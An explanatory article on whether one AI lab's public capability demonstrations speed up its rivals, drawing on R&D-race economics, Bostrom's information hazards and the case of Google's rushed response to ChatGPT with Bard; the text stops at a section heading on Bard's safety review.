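# Public AI capability demonstrations and the acceleration of competitors

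## What is a public capability demonstration, and what counts as acceleration by a rival?

A public capability demonstration is any act that lets outsiders see what an AI system can do, such as a product launch, a preview, published test results or a staged showing. The demonstrations that matter most come from frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are close behind in capability. These companies compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and they watch each other closely. When one shows something new, the others may decide to hurry. In 2023 OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release causes racing, lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and faster progress toward powerful AI.

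It is much harder to show that one laboratory's launch accelerated a rival's than to claim it, partly because so much of a laboratory's work happens out of sight. The claim is easy to make about almost any pair of launches.

### From training run to product

Developers of a frontier model first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed the model huge amounts of text, images and other material so that it learns general patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build a usable system around the model, with features such as a chat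 window, web access and filters against harmful output, and deploy it, sometimes to their own staff well before any customer.

Outsiders usually see little of a new model until late in its release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the steps of a long release: internal use, trusted outside testers, trials on part of the user base, a few products or countries, and finally general availability. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and publicly described the model in its *System Card* (2026) six weeks later, on April 7. According to the current version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic apparently also put Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 to work in-house before launching them, and OpenAI apparently did so with GPT-5.5. A laboratory's internal capability, meaning what its unreleased systems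 can do, therefore tends to exceed that of its products, and rivals have to guess by how much. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper, treats the delay before rivals find out as a "deployment lag".

A public capability demonstration can be a research paper, such as the one OpenAI published on GPT-3 in May 2020, or a test score, which doesn't require a product. It can also be a preview, in which the developer describes a model that most people cannot use. Anthropic published a 244-page document on Mythos Preview, and according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published such a document without putting the model on sale. A product launch is also a demonstration, and it lets anyone try the system.

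Some leaks are borderline cases of public capability demonstrations. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* described a memo in which Altman told employees that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud and expected to have it ready in "a few weeks". OpenAI released it in late April as GPT-5.5. Readers of the memo learned what Altman thought of the model without seeing it do anything, though that difference may not matter much to a competitor deciding what to do next month.

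It is uncertain whether rivals will keep getting such glimpses. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what laboratories would do with models that can carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal and a fifth expected a public launch. Participants also named pressures toward disclosure: the need to earn money from new capabilities, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting.

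### What a rival can learn from watching

Sometimes competitors learn only that a capability exists. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score. OpenAI had not released the model, so outsiders could not buy, test or copy it. A result like this is a feasibility proof, which shows that something can be done but not how to do it. How much an observer learns from it depends on what they already believed. Google DeepMind's own system reached the same score on the same problems, so its researchers had little to learn from OpenAI's result, while a laboratory that had dismissed the approach would have learned much more.

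Other demonstrations reveal part of the method. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone with enough hardware could run and adapt it. Users could also read the reasoning behind each answer, and other developers could study that text and train their own models on it. The Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that showing the reasoning was unusual at the time. Developers still didn't have everything, because weights can be published without the training data or code. The famously low training cost was also mostly DeepSeek's own figure, which later analysts questioned.

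Rivals can also learn from a demonstration that people want the product. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so many customers tried to sign up that within days the company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. K3 performed about as well as models already on the market, so competitors learned little about what was feasible, but they could see how much demand a newcomer had attracted. The public's response to ChatGPT in late 2022 also showed demand, on a far larger scale.

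### Four signs of acceleration

Acceleration means that a rival does something sooner, or with more resources, than it had planned before the demonstration. A company that launches a model every six weeks has not accelerated if it keeps the same pace after a competitor's demonstration, even if that pace is fast.

The plainest sign that a rival has accelerated is a launch earlier than planned, but outsiders seldom know the original date. Nine developers in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* disclosed some kind of roadmap of coming models, features or products, which gives observers at least something to compare launches with.

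A company may also move staff or computing power from one project to another. In the extreme case it sets up a crash program, an emergency project that takes people, chips and management attention from other work to meet a short deadline. A milder shift accompanied the Spud memo. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would shut down Sora, its video app, to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities. This is clear evidence of redirection, but not yet of a reaction to a rival, since a laboratory with no competitors could also need the chips for its next model.

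Higher spending is the hardest sign of acceleration to interpret, because spending on AI has been climbing anyway. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, took in $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, by Taboga's figures. Almost any demonstration in between came before a rise in some company's budget. Spending above an already announced budget is better evidence than spending more than last year.

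The fourth sign is shortened review, meaning less time for testing a model and fixing the problems found. Outsiders can see part of this in how long external testers get. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not state how long they had access. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which launched in February 2026. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. These figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that the blogger miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked. The list covers only launches for which somebody disclosed a duration, and it shows no steady decline. For example, METR, an independent evaluation group, got access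 to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 launch. A short testing window is a reason to ask what happened, but it doesn't show that a rival was the cause.

### Launching early and starting new research

A laboratory can respond to a demonstration by releasing an already trained model sooner than planned, or by starting research it would not otherwise have done. The earlier release takes weeks, because the laboratory still has to test the model, build the product software and find enough servers. New research takes months, because the laboratory must first work out what to train, and pre-training alone can take months.

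Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) reports that DeepMind produced a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, took 23 months. Laboratories now have far more chips and experience, so these intervals are not a reliable guide to future ones. They do show that competitors still had a lot of work to do after OpenAI had proved GPT-3 was feasible and published a paper about it.

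A demonstration can speed up a rival's release of a model or its development of new capabilities. If a company responds by launching a finished model three weeks early, customers get it sooner and testers may lose three weeks, but the company's internal capability doesn't change. Extra revenue and user feedback might speed up the next model, though more slowly and indirectly. If the demonstration instead persuades the company to put a year of work into an approach it had ignored, the frontier may advance. Timing offers a rough check. When a large new model appears within days of a rival's demonstration, its developer must already have trained it, so the demonstration can at most have changed when the public saw it.

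### What would count as evidence

To claim that a demonstration accelerated a particular rival, one would want three pieces of evidence:

1. The order of events. The rival acted after it learned of the demonstration.
2. A stated motive. Someone involved in the decision named the demonstration as a reason, preferably in a document from the time.
3. A changed plan. Some record shows the date, budget or staffing that the rival had intended before, and how it departed from that.

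Stated motives are not fully reliable, because executives may point to a competitor to get a bigger budget or avoid mentioning one to look calm. The definition of acceleration requires a changed plan, which is the evidence companies are least likely to publish. Even all three kinds of evidence together don't show what would have happened without the demonstration, since a company might have changed the same plan a month later for some other reason.

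The order of events is the easiest to establish, and it can rule a claim out. If a company committed itself before it had any word of the demonstration, the demonstration did not cause the commitment. Leaks complicate this test, because a company that hears about a launch in advance can react before it happens. But when laboratories launch every few weeks, order is very weak evidence that a demonstration caused what followed. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of model capability. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top spot, and the median one held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks apart by Epoch's dates, or six weeks apart according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026). On February 5, 2026,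 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex, and neither company can have built its model in response to the other's launch.

Rivals launch models so often that it is hard to tell whether a demonstration prompted a launch that followed it. Epoch's table has at least ten Gemini and Claude launches between November 18, 2025, when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, and June 9, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. By a rough calculation, the chance that Google or Anthropic would launch something within 30 days of a randomly chosen day in that period is about 76%. An OpenAI demonstration that influenced nobody would therefore still seem to have prompted a launch within a month about three times out of four. Including Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories would raise the figure.

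Companies also have reasons to launch quickly that are unrelated to any particular demonstration. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that developers recoup much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay costs money. On that view, a laboratory launches as soon as it can, regardless of what its rivals have just released. Regulation and practical constraints can also affect launch dates. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases and found 68 cases in which a company delayed or withheld a model in those markets relative to the United States. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to causes such as scarce computing power, language support or an unready product.

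Kimi K3 illustrates the limits of inferring cause from the order of events. A few days after its release, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used ranking. Some commentators have speculated that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve to release when a competitor pulls ahead. Taboga acknowledges that the sequence fits such a strategy but says that "no public evidence confirms it". Similarly, Nvidia's stock fell 17% between January 24 and 27, 2025, as investors assessed R1, but companies were reporting earnings at the same time, and he does not estimate how much of the fall was due to DeepSeek.

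The main cases vary considerably in how much of this evidence they offer. Google redirected staff and brought products forward after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of the first version of o1 in September 2024. In the months after DeepSeek released R1, American companies, including OpenAI, released open-weight models of their own. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave only selected users access. In the most recent case, Claude Opus 5 launched soon after Kimi K3, and so far the order of events is the only evidence of acceleration.

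## How does one lab's demonstration change what its rivals do?

A demonstration may change a rival's plans by convincing people there that a project will work, that customers want it, or that shareholders will blame them for skipping it. It may also give them something they can use directly, such as the new system's answers. Most of these effects can occur even when the demonstrating laboratory keeps its method secret.

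### A doubtful project becomes a safer bet

A laboratory can fund only some of the projects its researchers propose, and it turns many down because they would probably fail. When a rival shows that one of them is feasible, that alone raises managers' estimate of its chance of success, and the project may now look worth the money.

In a hypothetical example, a project costs $50 million and pays $300 million if it succeeds. A laboratory that puts the chance of success at 10% expects a return of $30 million, for a net loss of $20 million. Then a rival demonstrates the result, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 80%. The expected return is now $240 million, for a net gain of $190 million.

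The demonstration didn't need to be nearly that convincing. The project breaks even at about a 17% chance of success, so a modest increase in the laboratory's estimate would have been enough. A laboratory that had already put the chance at 40% expected to gain $70 million and would have started anyway, though the demonstration might persuade it to spend more.

These figures assume that the second laboratory to succeed still earns $300 million, which is generous. If coming second pays only $60 million, the project loses $2 million on average even with an 80% chance of success, and the laboratory should not pursue it. But suppose that a laboratory that finishes within six months can still share the market and earn $200 million, and that hurrying raises the cost to $90 million. With the same 80% chance, the rushed project gains $70 million on average. A poor reward for second place can therefore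 make a rival give up or start a crash program, depending on whether finishing sooner would earn enough to justify the extra cost.

In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) writes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. He discusses this under "idea hazards", which come from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. The idea may be all that a capable developer needs to work out the details. He distinguishes these from "data hazards", which come from specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these hazards are.

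In 1986 IBM researchers made a breakthrough in superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance, and other groups raced to improve on it. Jansen (1999) uses this case in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race* to illustrate the "informational effect". Firms working on the same problem face the same underlying difficulty, so one firm's early success makes the others more optimistic and more willing to invest.

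The argument depends on that shared difficulty. If a lab succeeded because it had data or chips that nobody else could get, its rivals should raise their estimates of their own chances by much less than in the invented example. Among AI labs, the usual example of a feasibility proof is OpenAI's o1, because OpenAI showed the results of long reasoning while hiding most of the reasoning.

### Learning where to look

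A lab with several approaches that might work has to divide its chips and researchers among them. If a rival succeeds with one, the lab can drop the others and put all its resources into that one. This saves time even if the lab already expected one of them to succeed eventually.

IBM's discovery of high-temperature superconductivity also showed other groups which materials to try. Its material was a copper-oxide ceramic, while most earlier work had concentrated on metals and alloys. In AI, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 pointed other laboratories toward very large general-purpose language models. Meta's later replication, OPT-175B, had the same number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

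Rivals need some hint of the approach to follow a lab's demonstration. A test score alone may leave them guessing, but a score with a remark about the type of training may be enough. The hint can also mislead them, because the first approach to work isn't necessarily the best, and a lab may drop a better line of its own research to follow it.

### Customers and shareholders

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a demonstration revealing demand. Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*, reported six days after the launch that more than a million people had used it and that OpenAI had stopped accepting new sign-ups because it couldn't keep up. Companies that had been unsure whether the public wanted a chatbot could now see that it did, without doing their own market research.

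Rivals still had to guess what the public would pay for a chatbot. ChatGPT was free and carried no advertisements, and Altman said at the time that its operating costs were "eye-watering" and that OpenAI would have to make money from it somehow. Rivals could see how many people wanted the product for free, which is weak evidence that it would be profitable.

Demonstrations also reach investors and board members who would never read a research paper. They see a competitor's product and ask why their own company has nothing like it. Executives who had sensibly decided to wait now have to defend that decision, and announcing something may be easier. Carpenter's column is an early example of this outside pressure. He noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had earned $149 billion the previous year from search and its other web properties, and he quoted a TechCrunch editor who thought Google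 should be scared of ChatGPT.

Carpenter himself was calmer, and thought it was too early to talk of upstarts replacing Google. He argued that Alphabet had little to gain from rushing out early products that could damage trust or reduce its existing revenue. If he was right, Google's shareholders had reason to want the company to wait. But people notice a launch that attracts a million users more easily than the harm done by a hasty response.

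Investors can react fast, as the 17% fall in Nvidia's share price after DeepSeek released R1 suggests, although Nvidia sells chips to the laboratories and doesn't compete with them as they do with each other. The fall doesn't show that any board ordered its company to hurry. Boards seldom publish their discussions, so the evidence that investor pressure speeds up laboratories is mostly circumstantial.

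### Learning from the system's answers

Once a system is on sale, a rival can open an account, ask it thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers. Developers call this distillation. In March 2023, for example, Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. DeepSeek's R1 gave developers more to copy because it showed its reasoning as well as its answers.

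Distillation helps a follower copy behavior that the leader's system already shows, but a rival that wants to overtake the leader still has to do its own research. Bostrom lists other ways companies learn from competitors, including watching how they make and market products, taking those products apart and hiring their employees. A public launch makes the product easier to examine and may also help recruiters identify people to hire.

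This channel requires access to the system, so a laboratory can largely close it by showing a result without offering the product. It can also sell a product but hide the reasoning behind the answers. Neither step does much about the other channels, because managers can believe a result, customers can want a product and investors can worry about it without knowing how the system works.

### Why ChatGPT had more effect than GPT-3.5

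OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Developers could already pay to use GPT-3.5 models through OpenAI's programming interface before ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022. Researchers at a rival laboratory could have tested them too, and probably had a fair idea of what such models could do. Carpenter noted that Alphabet and its subsidiary DeepMind were already investing heavily in large language models. ChatGPT therefore gave Google's researchers little new evidence that such a system was feasible.

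ChatGPT's new form let anyone with a web browser hold a conversation with it without paying or writing code. OpenAI had also trained it specifically for dialogue, so the change went somewhat beyond the interface, but the underlying ability to write an essay or a piece of software mostly existed already. The TechCrunch editor whom Carpenter quoted made the same distinction that week, saying that people had long imagined something like ChatGPT replacing a search engine and that "this delivery of OpenAI's underlying technology" came closest to showing how it would work.

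The demand was also new, or at least newly visible. ChatGPT gained a million users in under a week, which drew headlines about the future of Google that a few thousand developers experimenting with an interface would not have drawn. Those headlines reached the people who set budgets. Part of ChatGPT's effect may have been to make executives aware of what their researchers already knew.

Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk created by drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. He had adversaries in mind. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and public discussion of the most potent ones narrows the search. A company choosing among research projects has a milder version of the same problem. Bostrom suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how promising it is, and ChatGPT generated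 a lot of buzz. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because people infer from the secrecy that it must be valuable.

Google could have reacted to GPT-3.5 when developers first got access to it, but its emergency effort came after ChatGPT. This suggests that rivals don't respond only to what a system can do. The comparison is imperfect, because ChatGPT introduced the chat window, free access and extra training together, and nobody can say how much each contributed to Google's response.

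### Being open about results and being open about methods

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness about science and source code separately from openness about capabilities, safety techniques and goals, because he expects them to have different consequences.

Bostrom worries mainly about the sharing of science and code. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the frontier. A leader with competitors close behind can't pause without losing the lead. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes another six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A careful team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. A safeguard that makes the system slower creates the same problem. A larger group of competitors is also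 more likely to include at least one that will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

A demonstration that reveals only results doesn't give anyone the algorithms, so Bostrom's argument applies much more strongly to a release like R1, with its published weights, than to a test score. He writes that openness about capabilities has "a mixed effect". It gives outsiders, including governments, a clearer view of what is coming and helps them prepare. But he cites a formal model in which the race becomes more dangerous when competitors can see each other's capabilities, even if nobody learns anything about how to build the system.

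Bostrom also expected a little more openness to have at most a modest influence on the speed of AI development, and he gave more weight to how close the race would be. This is a reason not to assume that every launch speeds up development much. However, he was describing an industry in which researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, so one more disclosure added little to what was already public. Leading laboratories now publish much less about how they build their best models, so a demonstration can be a larger share of what competitors see.

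He also thought openness did less harm in the early years, because the information would have spread anyway by the time advanced AI arrived. That argument gets weaker as AI systems become more capable.

### When showing strength discourages rivals

All of these channels push a rival to do more, but a leader's progress can also lead a rival to do less. The follower sees that it is behind, concludes that it will probably lose and saves its money. According to Jansen, most of the economic literature on research races finds this "strategic effect".

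*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models two firms racing for a patent worth V. Each firm pays c per unit of time for research and has a chance μ of making the discovery in that time. Because μ rises with experience, a firm's expected profit per unit of time, μV − c, is negative at the start and becomes positive later. A firm racing alone would expect to make money overall, but if both firms stay until the end, both expect to lose money.

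In this model, any head start, however small, ends the race. The firm that starts earlier will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at once rather than spend money in the meantime.

The result holds only if the follower cannot jump ahead. If research has several stages, a firm that is behind may still finish the current stage first. If firms see each other's efforts only after a delay, a follower may catch up before the leader can respond. In either case, Fudenberg and colleagues find that firms compete hard when they are nearly even and that a follower drops out only when the leader is far enough ahead. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds a similar pattern in a two-stage race. The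 leader works harder than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower catches up.

A leader may therefore want to show its progress. In Gill (2008), *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, the leader sometimes reveals results even though they help its rival, because doing so signals commitment to the project and may lead the rival to quit. In an earlier version of the paper, the leader becomes more secretive as disclosure gives more away to the rival. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that excessively strong rewards for winning also discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs.

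Disclosure can also rescue a rival that was about to give up. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project can be solved at all. Both start with the same belief, α, that it can. If it can, each firm solves it at rate H. While both firms would announce a success, hearing nothing until time t lowers the belief to

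αe^(−2Ht) / (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

The 2 appears because each firm learns from its rival's silence as well as its own failures. An announced success immediately raises the belief to 1.

In equilibrium, a firm that solves the first stage early announces it and collects the reward, but one that solves it late keeps quiet, because its rival is close to quitting and the news would keep that rival in the race. In the paper's numerical example, the firms start out 80% confident that the problem is solvable and quit at time 0.294 if they have solved nothing. They stop announcing successes at time 0.103, about a third of the way to that deadline. Disclosure in this model gives the rival the solution, so it helps the rival more than proof of feasibility would. But proof of feasibility would also matter, because a firm that becomes sure the problem is solvable has more reason to keep trying.

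A demonstration can drive a rival out only if the rival is well behind, has little hope of leapfrogging the leader, would earn little by coming second, and could quit without losing much. These conditions mostly don't hold among the leading AI laboratories. A model typically tops Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks. The next model to top it may sometimes come from the same company, but leads are still short, and each new generation gives followers another chance to jump ahead. Coming second can also pay, as the rush of customers to Kimi K3 suggests.

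Staying out of the chatbot race in 2022 could also have cost Google money it was already earning, because a good enough chatbot might damage its search business. The model of Fudenberg and colleagues doesn't include this kind of loss. In it, a firm that drops out stops paying for research and loses nothing else.

AI laboratories have one advantage over the firms in these models. Jansen argues that a firm can't credibly claim an early discovery without revealing its contents, which helps its rivals catch up. A chatbot running on the company's own servers avoids much of this problem, because anyone can test it without seeing how it works. A laboratory can therefore prove its strength without revealing much, but its closest rivals are usually not far enough behind to be deterred.

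A leader with a secure advantage might prefer not to show its strength at all, as Bostrom argues about military technology. If secrets leak faster as the gap between two countries widens, the leader may gain little from rushing ahead and may just speed up both sides. He suggests the leader might do better to advance at the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable lead. A laboratory whose lead may last seven weeks has very little room to slow down.

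Demonstrations more plausibly deter rivals that are well behind the leading labs. A start-up that would need hundreds of millions of dollars to match last year's best models may see this year's and decide to build a product on one of them instead. Such decisions are easy to miss because a company that never trains a model has no model launch to count. Counting rivals' launches therefore tends to overstate how much demonstrations spur competitors.

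## What did Google do after ChatGPT and GPT-4?

Google responded to ChatGPT by rushing a chatbot to market. After GPT-4, it merged its two AI laboratories and had them build a stronger model. Outsiders know more about these decisions than about most reactions to a rival, because The New York Times obtained a memo and a recording within weeks and employees later talked to reporters. The fullest account is WIRED's March 2025 investigation, for which more than 50 current and former Google employees spoke to the magazine, according to Quartz. Google disputes part of what the reporters heard about its safety review.

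### A chatbot that few people could use

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google already had a similar system. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that December that Google's chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), could have rivaled ChatGPT. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, the design both chatbots use, and published it in 2017. The public knew LaMDA mostly because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had claimed in the summer of 2022 that it was sentient. The claim was false, but the attention it drew showed how fluent chatbots had become.

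Google let few outsiders use its language models. One exception was the novelist Robin Sloan, who tried a writing assistant built by Google researchers. He found it impressive at first and then disappointing in "a million little ways". Fortune (2023) remarks that another company might have released the experiment anyway. Even Google's own engineers could have trouble getting access to its most advanced models. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers often tried other companies' models first and only then looked for a way through Google's bureaucracy. Bloomberg's April 2023 report drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, and Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

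Google had reasons to hold back. Chatbots made things up and could produce abusive text, which might damage a brand that people trusted for accurate information. They also threatened Google's digital advertising business, which brought in more than 80% of its revenue, because users who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an ad.

At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity by keeping LaMDA to itself. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because it had more reputation to lose, according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. He added that Google did want to put its language models into real products. James Manyika, a senior vice president, also urged caution publicly that month. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes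 him on the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" that these technologies bring.

Co-founder Sergey Brin later told an audience at Stanford that Google had "messed up" by underinvesting in AI, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. Google may also have been too cautious, but only that explanation makes it look responsible, so there is reason to be a little wary when executives cite caution after a competitor has beaten them to market.

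Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, so at first ChatGPT can only have accelerated Google's decision to release one.

### The "code red"

Grant and Metz reported that ChatGPT led Google's management to declare a "code red". According to the memo and audio recording the newspaper obtained, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, had held a series of meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products. The reassignments were to last until a major conference in May.

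An Insider article, republished by the World Economic Forum as *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023), reports that the code red came less than a month after ChatGPT's launch. It also reports that Google planned to unveil 20 new AI products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features.

Google's response to ChatGPT is unusually good evidence of acceleration. Google acted within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a memo and a recording from the time link its actions to ChatGPT, and it moved people off other work. It is harder to say how soon Google would have released a chatbot without ChatGPT.

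Google also told employees to build products that could create images, as OpenAI's DALL-E did. More than three million people had already used DALL-E, so Google's managers could have reacted to it earlier. ChatGPT seems to have made them take all of OpenAI's products more seriously.

In March 2023, Pichai told the New York Times podcast "Hard Fork" that he "did not issue a code red", although he allowed that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. He did confirm pressing his teams to move urgently, according to Search Engine Journal's summary of the interview, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*. His denial is consistent with the original report, in which Grant and Metz attributed the code red to "Google's management" and not to Pichai personally. Retellings have obscured this distinction. When Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI over Google's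 Gemini in December 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) still credited Pichai with the first one. Who used the phrase matters little in practice, since the reassignments don't depend on it.

Pichai said in the same interview that Google had known about OpenAI's progress and the quality of its team, but that users' response to ChatGPT surprised him. This fits the view that Google learned mainly about demand from ChatGPT.

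OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT may also have shown Google that people would use a chatbot even if it made things up. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that Pichai later recalled being excited by the launch because he "knew the window had shifted". He said this with hindsight, but employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that Google's leaders had made a similar calculation, deciding that the public might forgive a new product's shortcomings if the company called it an "experiment". A company can know for years that customers want a product and still be afraid to sell a flawed version, but it has less to fear after a competitor has sold one and prospered.

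### A hundred days to build Bard

Google gave Sissie Hsiao, one of its vice presidents, 100 days to produce a rival to ChatGPT, according to WIRED. The project took about 100 people from other teams and a share of the company's scarce computing power. Hsiao told WIRED that the work was "like sprinting a marathon" and that Google wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

Pichai announced Google's chatbot, Bard, in a blog post on February 6, 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT appeared. In *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023), he said Google was opening Bard to "trusted testers" that day and would make it widely available in the coming weeks. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. News of Microsoft's plans had been circulating since January, and Google may well have wanted to announce its product first.

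Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, which made it a weaker chatbot than Google could have built. *Google announces 'Bard' powered by LaMDA* quotes Google as saying that this version needed much less computing power, so it could serve more users and collect more feedback. A chatbot uses chips every time someone asks it a question, and a small model can answer far more questions on the same hardware. Pichai gave caution as another reason, saying on "Hard Fork" that Google had deliberately not yet connected Bard to its most capable models. Both explanations are plausible.

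Google next looked for Bard's flaws. In mid-February Pichai emailed the whole company and asked employees to spend two to four hours each improving Bard's conversation. *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs* (Maxwell and Langley, 2023) reports that some resented the request, which came soon after mass layoffs. By Pichai's count, about 80,000 employees eventually tested Bard, along with 10,000 outsiders. If each employee gave the time he asked for, the total would be 160,000 to 320,000 hours, or roughly 80 to 160 years of full-time work. The real figure could be much lower, since the count may include employees who asked Bard only a few questions.

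Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch, starting with a waiting list in the United States and Britain. Hsiao's team roughly met its 100-day deadline if the count began in the first half of December, since March 21 was 100 days after December 11. Pichai warned employees that day that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*).

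Google clearly launched Bard earlier than it otherwise would have, but Bard did little to advance the frontier because it was a small version of an existing model with a chat interface.

### What the rush cost

Bard's most famous mistake appeared in Google's promotional material before the public could use the chatbot. Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake". Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after it came to light.

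The telescope error probably doesn't account for the whole loss. The shares fell on February 8, the day after Microsoft presented the new Bing, so investors may have been reacting to both events. Doubts about whether Google could defend its search business explain a $100 billion loss more easily than a wrong answer about astronomy does, though the error gave investors a vivid reason for those doubts. Google had made the announcement to reassure people that it was keeping up, so the episode also shows how a rushed response can backfire.

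WIRED reported that some research areas at Google ran short of servers as the company gave priority to its chatbot and main models. The affected researchers were presumably working on projects that Google had considered worthwhile before ChatGPT. Google as a whole may therefore have accelerated less than Bard did, and some of its research probably slowed down. Any such slowdown is much harder to measure than Google's 2023 product launches, because it would include experiments that the company didn't run.

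Google also tightened its limits on what researchers could publish, according to WIRED. OpenAI had used the transformer, which Google had published openly, to build a product that threatened Google's main business. Keeping new methods secret was an obvious way to avoid a repeat, but it also meant that competitors and academic researchers would learn less from Google's work. A public demonstration can therefore reduce the information in circulation if it makes other companies more secretive.

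Google also had reasons other than competition for controlling publication. It had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over research on fairness. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, told Bloomberg that Google questioned whether he could use his Google affiliation on a paper he co-authored in late 2022, which argued that large AI models can't be both robust and private. He dropped the affiliation and left the company in February 2023. These disputes seem to concern criticism more than trade secrets, and Gebru and Mitchell's departures came well before ChatGPT.

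Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg that he saw "some positive changes" coming from the code red. Employees who thought Google's reviews and bureaucracy had kept useful technology from the public had reason to agree.

### The argument over Bard's safety review

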